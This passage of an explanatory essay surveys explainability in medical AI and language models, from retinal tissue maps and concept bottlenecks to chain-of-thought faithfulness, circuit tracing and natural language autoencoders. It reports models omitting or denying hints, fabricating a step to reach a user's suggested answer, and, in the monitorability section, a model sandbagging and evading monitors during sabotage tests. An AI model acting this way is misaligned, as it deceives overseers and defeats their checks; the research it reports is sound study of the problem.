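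De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral. Its error rate was 5.5 percent too, so the readable middle stage did not affect accuracy. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the two-stage system's error rate rose to 46.6 percent because the first network labeled unfamiliar-looking tissue as additional retinal layers. The advantage of the middle stage was that a doctor could see those extra layers on the map, whereas the single network would have given only a wrong referral.

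The repair also took little work. The researchers marked tissues on 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the first network, leaving the second unchanged. The system then made four errors in 116 patients, or 3.4 percent. Five specialists with access to the notes each made between two and four errors on the same patients. In a small trial with 61 scans from a third type of scanner, retraining with only six marked scans reduced the error rate from 16.4 to 9.8 percent.

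The system runs five copies of the first network, so doctors can also compare their maps to see where the scan itself is unclear. The maps match where the image is sharp and differ where it is ambiguous. This is useful because experts often disagree. Even with all the information, the eight experts were unanimous on only 63.5 percent of cases.

The second step remains a black box. A doctor can check whether the fluid on the map is there, but can't tell why that amount of fluid led to an urgent referral rather than a semi-urgent one. The second network also can't take a sign of disease into account if the map has no class for it. De Fauw and colleagues suggest adding more layers of information to the map for such diseases.

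### Concept bottleneck models

A tissue map suits diseases that change the structure of the retina. Other diagnoses depend on findings that doctors describe in words, and a concept bottleneck model uses such findings as an intermediate step. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines it as a model that first predicts concepts chosen by people and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. On a knee X-ray, one concept might be whether bone spurs are present.

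A doctor can correct a concept and see what follows. Suppose the final stage rates arthritis with an invented formula:

severity = 2 × (bone spurs) + 1 × (narrowed joint)

The network gives bone spurs 0.1 and narrowing 0.9, so the severity is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The doctor sees a spur that the network missed and changes 0.1 to 1, which raises the severity to 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. A heat map doesn't allow this, because it has nothing for the doctor to correct. The 2020 paper reports that such corrections substantially improved accuracy, and that its bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks even without them.

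Many models pass on raw scores that have no fixed maximum, so correcting a concept doesn't always mean setting its score to 1. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), developers usually set the score to the 95th percentile of the network's scores for that concept if it is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

Correcting one concept at a time takes effort, and findings tend to occur together. For example, a knee with bone spurs is more likely to have a narrowed joint. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses models that represent these correlations with a joint probability distribution, so correcting one concept can also update the others.

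### Leakage

A concept score can carry more than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage. Take eight invented patients, all with either mild or severe arthritis:

| Bone spurs | Arthritis | Patients | Network's score for spurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Severe | 2 | 0.9 |
| Present | Mild | 2 | 0.8 |
| Absent | Severe | 2 | 0.2 |
| Absent | Mild | 2 | 0.1 |

If a score above 0.5 means "present", the network is right about bone spurs in every patient. Spurs don't help predict severity in this group, since half the patients with them have severe arthritis and so do half the patients without. Yet the final stage can use the exact score to separate severe from mild cases perfectly. A doctor who reads "bone spurs: 0.9" correctly learns that the patient has spurs, but can't tell that the model is using the score as a code for severity.

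*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses this with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information about the final answer leaks when

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

For the eight patients, the true concept provides 0 bits of information about severity and the predicted score provides 1 bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

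Leakage can also cause a doctor's accurate correction to make the answer worse. For example, a patient with mild arthritis has a score of 0.8 for spurs, and a doctor confirms that the spurs are present. The software replaces 0.8 with the 95th percentile, which here is 0.9, and the final stage now wrongly classes the arthritis as severe.

Developers can't detect leakage by checking accuracy, because leakage often makes the final answers more accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a better check, in which the final stage receives only concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. If its answers are still accurate, those concepts must contain other information. In one of the paper's examples, a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

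How much a model leaks depends partly on how it is trained. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares two approaches. In joint training, the two stages learn together and are rewarded for both correct concepts and correct final answers, so the first stage is rewarded for passing along any information that helps the second. In independent training, the first stage learns only to predict concepts and the second learns from their true values, so the second never learns to read a code like the one in the table. But it trains on clean yes-or-no values and then receives uncertain estimates for real patients. The retinal system also kept the first network's training separate from the referrals, so that network was not rewarded for encoding a referral in its tissue map.

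Another remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which would remove the code in the example. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still happens. For instance, a network could mark an unimportant concept as present whenever the disease is severe, and make a few errors on that concept as a result.

Strict remedies usually lose useful information, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything relevant in an image. Some designs therefore add a bypass that carries further information from the image to the final stage. *In Defense of Information Leakage* points out that removing this bypass can make the models much less accurate. But with a bypass, a doctor who corrects a concept can't be sure how much of the answer depends on that concept.

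A bypass can also make leakage scores misleadingly low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two variants with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts, which means the concepts didn't explain its decisions. These figures come from a single training run for each design, but the problem with the fourth doesn't depend on its exact score.

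A more basic doubt is whether the network has learned the concepts at all. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to see which parts of an image affected each concept, and found that those parts corresponded to nothing meaningful. A model might, for example, predict a bird's wing colour from the background. These methods belong to the same family that Adebayo and colleagues tested, so some of the fault could lie with the explanations of the concepts rather than the concepts themselves.

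### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains a diagnosis by comparing the image with earlier cases. During training it learns a set of typical image parts, called prototypes, such as a patch of a particular kind of tumour. For a new image, it measures how closely some part of the image resembles each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. If a scan matches one tumour prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and another with 0.3, and their weights are 2 and 1, the score for "tumour" is 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. The doctor sees each matching patch beside its prototype, with its share of the score.

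These comparisons are part of the calculation, so unlike a heat map they don't have to be estimated afterwards. Radiologists also learn from typical cases, so the format is familiar to them. But the network measures similarity with its own internal features, so a doctor can see that it matched two patches without knowing whether the match was based on texture, brightness or a flaw that both scanners produced.

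Only two of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested prototype networks of this type with clinicians. One found that the explanations raised clinicians' confidence whether the model was right or wrong.

### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods fail in ways that make them unsuitable for supporting decisions about individual patients. They recommend that hospitals rely instead on thorough internal and external validation, which means testing a model both on patients like those in its training data and on patients from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explanations for medical AI.

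*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a regulatory perspective. Many of the AI-based devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared use black boxes. Requiring explanations of their outputs would in practice mean adding post-hoc explanations, whose faithfulness is in doubt.

Doctors have good reason to take this view seriously. They prescribe some drugs without knowing the full mechanism, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Testing a model on enough patients can show that it misses one cancer in ten, which a heat map can't show.

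*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits such criticisms and defends a role for explanation. The retinal system shows what that role might be. Its average error rate was 5.5 percent for patients scanned on one type of machine, which did not indicate that the rate would be 46.6 percent on another. Validation on the new machine revealed the failure, as Ghassemi and colleagues would expect, but it required 116 cases with known outcomes. The tissue map could reveal the failure with the first patient, before anyone had collected those cases.

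The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues make their recommendation "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", and their objection is strongest against explanations added afterwards. It is weaker against a design whose intermediate output a doctor can check against the scan. Such a design still needs validation, because a correct tissue map can lead to a wrong referral. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* (2026) likewise recommends explanations for cancers of the gullet that correspond to signs doctors already look for, such as irregular small blood vessels, but only as a supplement to testing on new patients.

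### What happens when clinicians use the explanations

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with a system that explained its diagnosis in detailed dermatological terms than with one that gave only the diagnosis. Because both systems gave a diagnosis, the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. With so few images, the gain may not be the same in a clinic.

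A heat map added less in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, one of the few that Ud Din and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. If the researchers had compared only the first and last figures, they might have credited the heat map with an improvement that came almost entirely from the prediction.

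In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read the same 912 images first without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them. They improved from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and read about a quarter faster the second time, but a second reading is likely to be quicker and more accurate even without heat maps.

The only study in the review that tested explanations during live patient care took place in an emergency department. Its 45 physicians received predictions from an accurate model, with Grad-CAM heat maps, and did not change their diagnoses. Clinicians have responded better to concept-based explanations. In a pregnancy ultrasound study involving 46 clinicians and six hospitals, the clinicians found the marked-up anatomy useful in 72.4 percent of cases, though this rating does not show that their diagnoses improved.

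People's ratings of an explanation can be a poor guide to how much it helps them. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. But when researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of AI output, what the doctors understood often differed from what they thought they understood. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made the system harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate.

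The greatest danger is that an explanation persuades a doctor to accept a wrong answer. Only six of the 51 studies tested this directly, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified. In one, clinicians followed the model's advice in 86 percent of the misclassified cases. Two of the six found that explanations made decisions safer, and both used explanations designed to keep doctors from agreeing automatically. One used "frictional" AI, which slows the doctor down, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like the two sides in a court case.

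## Language models: stated reasons and traced computation

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a doctor asks why it suggested pneumonia, it can answer in sentences, unlike a heat map. But it also produces those sentences by predicting tokens, which doesn't guarantee that they describe how it reached the diagnosis.

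Researchers can also look inside the network for the reasons behind an answer. This takes far more work than asking the model, because they have to trace arithmetic over enormous lists of numbers. They have done both for a few answers, and the model's stated reasons don't always match the computation they traced.

### Writing out the steps

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that models did much better on complex problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write a passage of "thinking" before the answer. Users can read that passage in some of these models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

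Writing out intermediate steps helps a language model because each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add these two numbers from its own text to get 408. Here the chain of thought is part of the process that produced the answer, not an explanation added afterwards.

But a model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study that found this by examining the numbers inside models while they wrote. The study calls this "Reasoning Theater".

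Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written steps by altering them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the text. If someone changes 68 to 78 in the multiplication and the model answers 418, it was using the written step. If it still answers 408, it may have corrected the mistake, or it may have worked out the answer without using the step. According to *Lie to Me*, faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the chain as well as on the model.

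Another approach avoids the problem by having the model translate a question into formal symbols so that a conventional program can solve it. A person can follow the program's steps, as with MYCIN's rules, but not the model's translation. *Lie to Me* points out that this works only for structured problems, because many open-ended questions have no such translation.

### Planting a hint

Tampering shows whether a model uses what it writes. To find out whether it leaves something out, researchers plant an influence themselves and look for it in the text:

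1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Suppose the hint changes 80 answers out of 200, and the chains of thought for 20 of those 80 mention it. The rate is 20/80, or 25 percent, because the 120 questions on which the hint had no visible effect are excluded. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a few of the 80 changes may have been unrelated to the hint.

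Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought never mentioned that text.

In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that the models often failed to mention what had driven their answers, in some cases mentioning it as little as 25 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that some models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* reviews another study, which found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones but used only one type of hint, in which the user appears to favour an answer.

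The part of the output a person reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis in which the thinking passage acknowledged the hint in 87.5 percent of cases and the final answer in only 28.6 percent, so someone who read only the answer would usually have missed the hint's influence. A keyword search is a crude measure, though, because it can count a passage that mentions a hint only to reject it. The 87.5 and 25 percent figures also come from different experiments, so the difference between them isn't evidence that models improved between 2025 and 2026.

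*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to check option C first. If the model then finds a sound argument for C and answers accordingly, the written argument did produce the answer, even though the model left out why it checked C first. On this view, the explanation is incomplete but not false.

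This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication. But it doesn't apply to outright denials, and the omitted part may be what the reader needs. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion would want to know if it had agreed only because the question revealed the doctor's own diagnosis.

### A chain of thought that is harder to monitor

Developers also use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. A monitor, often another language model, searches the text for signs that a model is breaking its instructions. The text doesn't have to explain everything, but it does have to contain evidence of the misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability. *Lie to Me* reviews earlier work which found that monitorability varies sharply between model families, and that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

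On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text.

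These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. In the company's other tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Astra may therefore behave better than its predecessor but be harder to check. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more computation before it writes each token, so less of its reasoning needs to appear in the text. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried mainly that other companies might follow Astra and extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely unreadable, even if the loops had not made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

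### Replacing neurons with readable features

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produces a particular token. The method builds on the structure of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which sit between the attention layers, work on one token at a time. The frost network was a very small MLP.

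A typical neuron in these layers responds to many unrelated things, so labelling neurons would explain little about how the model works. One likely reason is that the model has more concepts than neurons and has to spread each concept over several of them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. Its units are called features. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

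error in reproducing the MLP outputs + λ × penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features off at any moment, which tends to make each one respond to something recognisable. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. People label a feature by reading passages that activate it. One feature might respond to Texas and another to numbers that end in 9.

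Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model, which stands in for the original. In tests on a smaller research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The researchers had excluded easy predictions, but that much disagreement still makes the replacement a poor guide to the original.

For a single prompt, researchers can make the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly. They measure the replacement's errors at each point and add them back as "error nodes", and they copy the original model's attention patterns without trying to explain them. This construction guarantees the match, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

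### Drawing and pruning the graph

An attribution graph shows how the active features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes contribute to one output token. The contribution along each arrow is

contribution = activation of the source × weight of the connection

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when it has to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in. In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node adds 0.3, so the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5. The contributions add up in this simple way only because the attention patterns are fixed.

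Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It converts the contributions to each node into shares that sum to 1, ignoring their signs. Here "Texas" has a 2/3.5, or 0.57, share of the input to "say Austin". The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", and "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the final output, the influence of "Dallas" along this path is 0.6 × 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.17. The program adds up the influence of all paths from each node to the output and removes the nodes with the smallest totals.

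Pruning usually removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers also group related features by hand.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

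The graph for the Dallas prompt has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut that skips "Texas". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together would not be expected to name California's capital.

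They also traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to a medical question like the ones MYCIN asked. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the pregnancy and blood pressure features were the strongest inputs to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named. Those features led to "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder disorders it had also represented.

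MYCIN would have given much the same reason to a doctor who typed WHY, and the model's own written rationale also named preeclampsia. The written and traced reasons agreed less clearly for a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that such pain could point to an immediately life-threatening heart condition. In the graph, the features for that condition received only weak input from any of his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the danger had influenced the choice of question.

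### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths to add 36 and 59. In simplified form, one path estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so together the paths give the right answer.

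Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact but the answer became 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 fit this pattern less well, giving 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They caution against reading too much into the exact digits, but the tests support the view that the model computes the size and the last digit separately.

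Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this version contained the same paths as before and none for carrying.

The written explanation describes the method that children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through the adjustment of its weights, which produced a different method. The result resembles the separate line of explanation that Wick and Thompson designed for REX, except that nobody designed the one in Claude.

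The example shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation can come from different processes. It covers one sum on one small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The model wrote its explanation after the answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used those words to work out the answer, and the same explanation might have been faithful.

### Working backwards from a hint

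Lindsey and colleagues also traced a chain of thought in which the written steps did come before the answer. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it.

In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's answer. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to the expected result. The actual cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. Whenever the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought ended at the new one. When the problem needed only the square root of 64, the model always calculated 8, whatever the user had suggested.

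The ordinary hint experiment would have shown that the user's answer influenced the model. The graph also showed which written step was false and how the model had arrived at it. But the researchers designed this example and already suspected what they would find. Discovering an unknown influence in an ordinary conversation would be harder. Even in this example, the graph couldn't show why the model had attended to the hint.

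### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The biggest gap in these graphs is that they treat attention as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked that option as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which depended largely on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

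Error nodes are another gap, because nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. For the largest set of Haiku features, the error in reproducing the MLP outputs was 21.7 percent on a normalised scale. In one test, a user wrote a request for malicious software in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to particular words in the request.

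By default, the graphs also omit features that are switched off, although a feature being off can be the real cause of an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. Familiar names suppress them, which lets the model answer. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, a researcher might need to know what switched those features off.

Even when the graph shows a connection, the original model may not behave as that connection predicts. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer. In the published examples, they usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer that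 gave the largest effect, so these tests were less detailed than the graphs.

The labels can be wrong too. While studying addition, the researchers at first labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 + 9". They found the error because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see which ones activated the feature. No one can list every sentence that might activate a feature for "harmful request", so a similar mistake there would be much harder to detect.

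### Words the model is ready to use

A more recent approach looks for words inside the model before it writes them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens for this. It estimates how a small change to the numbers in a middle layer would affect the final layer, and therefore which words the model would become more likely to write. For layer ℓ, they calculate

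Jℓ = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

where h is the list of numbers at a given layer. The average covers a thousand prompts and many positions in each. It picks out what the numbers generally dispose the model to write, instead of their effect in one particular sentence. Multiplying the current numbers by Jℓ, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the numbers that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed as predicted in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

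For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the result of each step in order, with 21 at the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. This is much easier to read than an attribution graph, but it doesn't show how the model got from one number to the next.

The lens may also help explain why models sometimes misdescribe what they do. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose lines were all about the same width. Claude could continue it, breaking lines at roughly the right place, but no character count appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, a count appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties inside the model changed that answer to 65 but did not change where it broke its lines.

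So the model seems to use some information that it doesn't hold in a form it can report, at least until someone asks. The paths for 36 + 59 may be another example, but the researchers didn't test them with the lens, and the longer calculation shows that some arithmetic passes through reportable steps.

The component that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's internal numbers, but it affected the model's reports far more than the rest did. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped in a different one. The new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials when they changed the readable component, and in 5 percent when they changed the remainder.

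The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model.

### Turning internal states into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that produces whole sentences, so the reader doesn't have to guess how a list of words fits together. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes the method's two parts, both language models. The first describes the numbers from one layer in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from this description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state.

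In the main practical test, an audit, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful clues, but it doesn't establish that each sentence is true, since an investigator can follow several leads and discard the bad ones.

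*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the reconstruction test can't catch individual false claims. In an invented example, the real internal state is (8, 3), and the description correctly states that the model is planning a rhyme for a sad poem. The second model turns that description into (7.8, 3.1), which is 0.22 away from the real state. If the description said "cheerful" instead of "sad", the result might be (7.8, 3.0), which is 0.20 away, so the false description would score slightly better. The test can push a claim toward the truth only if the claim noticeably changes the reconstruction.

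*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, the descriptions showed Claude recognising that it was in a test. It adds that descriptions can change from layer to layer, so an auditor should confirm a repeated theme by other means. It also warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions, because the model might learn to satisfy the reader while behaving as before.

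### Compared with a rule trace

MYCIN's history tree recorded the rules the program had used, and those rules were already close to English. A language model's stated reasons are easy to read, but they may not be what produced its answer. Researchers have to translate the computation that did produce the answer before people can read it.

| | MYCIN's rule trace | The model's written reasons | Attribution graphs | Readouts of internal states |
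|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Quotes the rules that the program used | May omit or deny an influence | A hypothesis that needs tests on the original model | Swapping a word often changes the answer as predicted, but descriptions can contain false claims |
| Readability | English rules, clear to a specialist | Ordinary sentences | Often hundreds of nodes, which take training to read | Lists of words, or sentences |
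| Coverage | Every rule in every consultation, but not all of the program code | Any answer, but only what the model puts into words | Useful for about a quarter of prompts, and then only in part | Only some of the model's internal activity |
| Cost | Years of writing rules, then very little per explanation | Some extra text | A separate network for each model, then expert study of each graph | An average over many prompts for word lists, or two trained models for sentences |

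Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the feature network needed to produce graphs would take about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The trained network can be reused for all later graphs of the same model, but someone still has to interpret each graph. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* proposes a method that needs no replacement model and extracts the relevant parts from a single run, which should remove much of the initial computation.

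In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let outside researchers make attribution graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The tools require access to a model's internal numbers, which a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet normally does not have. The hospital can ask the model for reasons, but it has to rely on the developer to trace the computation behind the model's answers.

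## Why the application domain shapes the design

What a hospital's doctors can find out about a commercial language model's answers depends on decisions that its developer made earlier. The builders of MYCIN, Full Spectrum Command and the retinal system also settled early on which questions a user could later ask. Their experience suggests an argument:

1. Users in different domains ask different questions.
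2. An explainer can answer only from what the system recorded, what its builders put in, or what someone can recover afterwards.
3. The data and the time available limit which of these sources a builder can use.
4. Builders therefore have to settle which explanations people will need before they build the system.

A domain here includes the subject, who is asking, what they want to know, what data the system works on and how much time people have. Students learned little from MYCIN's rules, for example, even though GUIDON taught the same medicine that MYCIN applied.

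| System | User | Typical question | Data | Timing | Source of the explanation | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Doctor | Why do you need this fact? | Findings the doctor types in | During the consultation | Rules and the history tree | No medical reasons behind the rules |
| NEOMYCIN | Medical student | Why ask this now? | Typed findings | During a practice case | Named tasks and metarules | Little about the causes of disease |
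| XPLAIN | Doctor choosing a dose | Why reduce the dose? | Laboratory values and patient history | During the consultation | Record of how the program was generated | No reason for the size of the reduction |
| Full Spectrum Command | Army captain | What was the platoon doing? | Log of simulated events | After the mission | Logged tasks and sentence templates | No reason for the order of the steps |
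| Credit scoring | Refused applicant | Why was I refused? | Table of named features | One letter after the decision | Attribution, counterfactual or readable model | Different methods give different reasons |
| Retinal scans | Eye doctor | What in the scan led to this referral? | Three-dimensional image | While reading the scan | Tissue map | No reasons for the step from map to referral |
| Language model | Almost anyone | Almost anything | Text | At once for written reasons, much later for a trace | The model's own words, or a traced graph | The words may not match the computation |

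The answers missing from the four hand-written systems are mostly information the programs could run without. The learned models do contain the steps, but people have to estimate them or make the network produce something readable as it runs.

### What people ask

In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) sorts explanations by the knowledge needed to produce them. That knowledge may concern the particular case, the field, or how knowledge in the field is organised. At each of these three levels he distinguishes four kinds: what things exist, how their properties relate by definition, what causes what, and how the system itself works. The resulting grid has 12 cells and 20 types of answer.

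A typical advisory system could give only four of the 20. It could classify a case, recommend an action and, like MYCIN, answer "how?" and "why?" The knowledge needed for the others was usually missing, or programmers had "compiled away" the parts that the program could run without.

The same grid applies to any field, and Gilbert's group used it in a program that advised people on social security benefits. So the first premise holds only in a weaker form. People in different domains seem to share a common set of questions but ask some more often than others.

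Users also differ in what surprises them. Gilbert argues that people mostly want an explanation when they can't account for a result themselves, so a specialist and a student may question different parts of the same diagnosis. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, describe engineers who use an expert system in their daily work and often need only a highlighted keyword as an explanation. When the same engineers defend a decision at a formal review, their audience needs background information and an explanation of the overall goals.

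Designers can't discover these needs just by counting the questions people type into an existing system. Gilbert reports that conversations between people are full of explanations, while people using computers rarely ask for any, even when a hidden person is playing the part of the computer. Users may not expect a useful answer.

### Collecting reasons at the start

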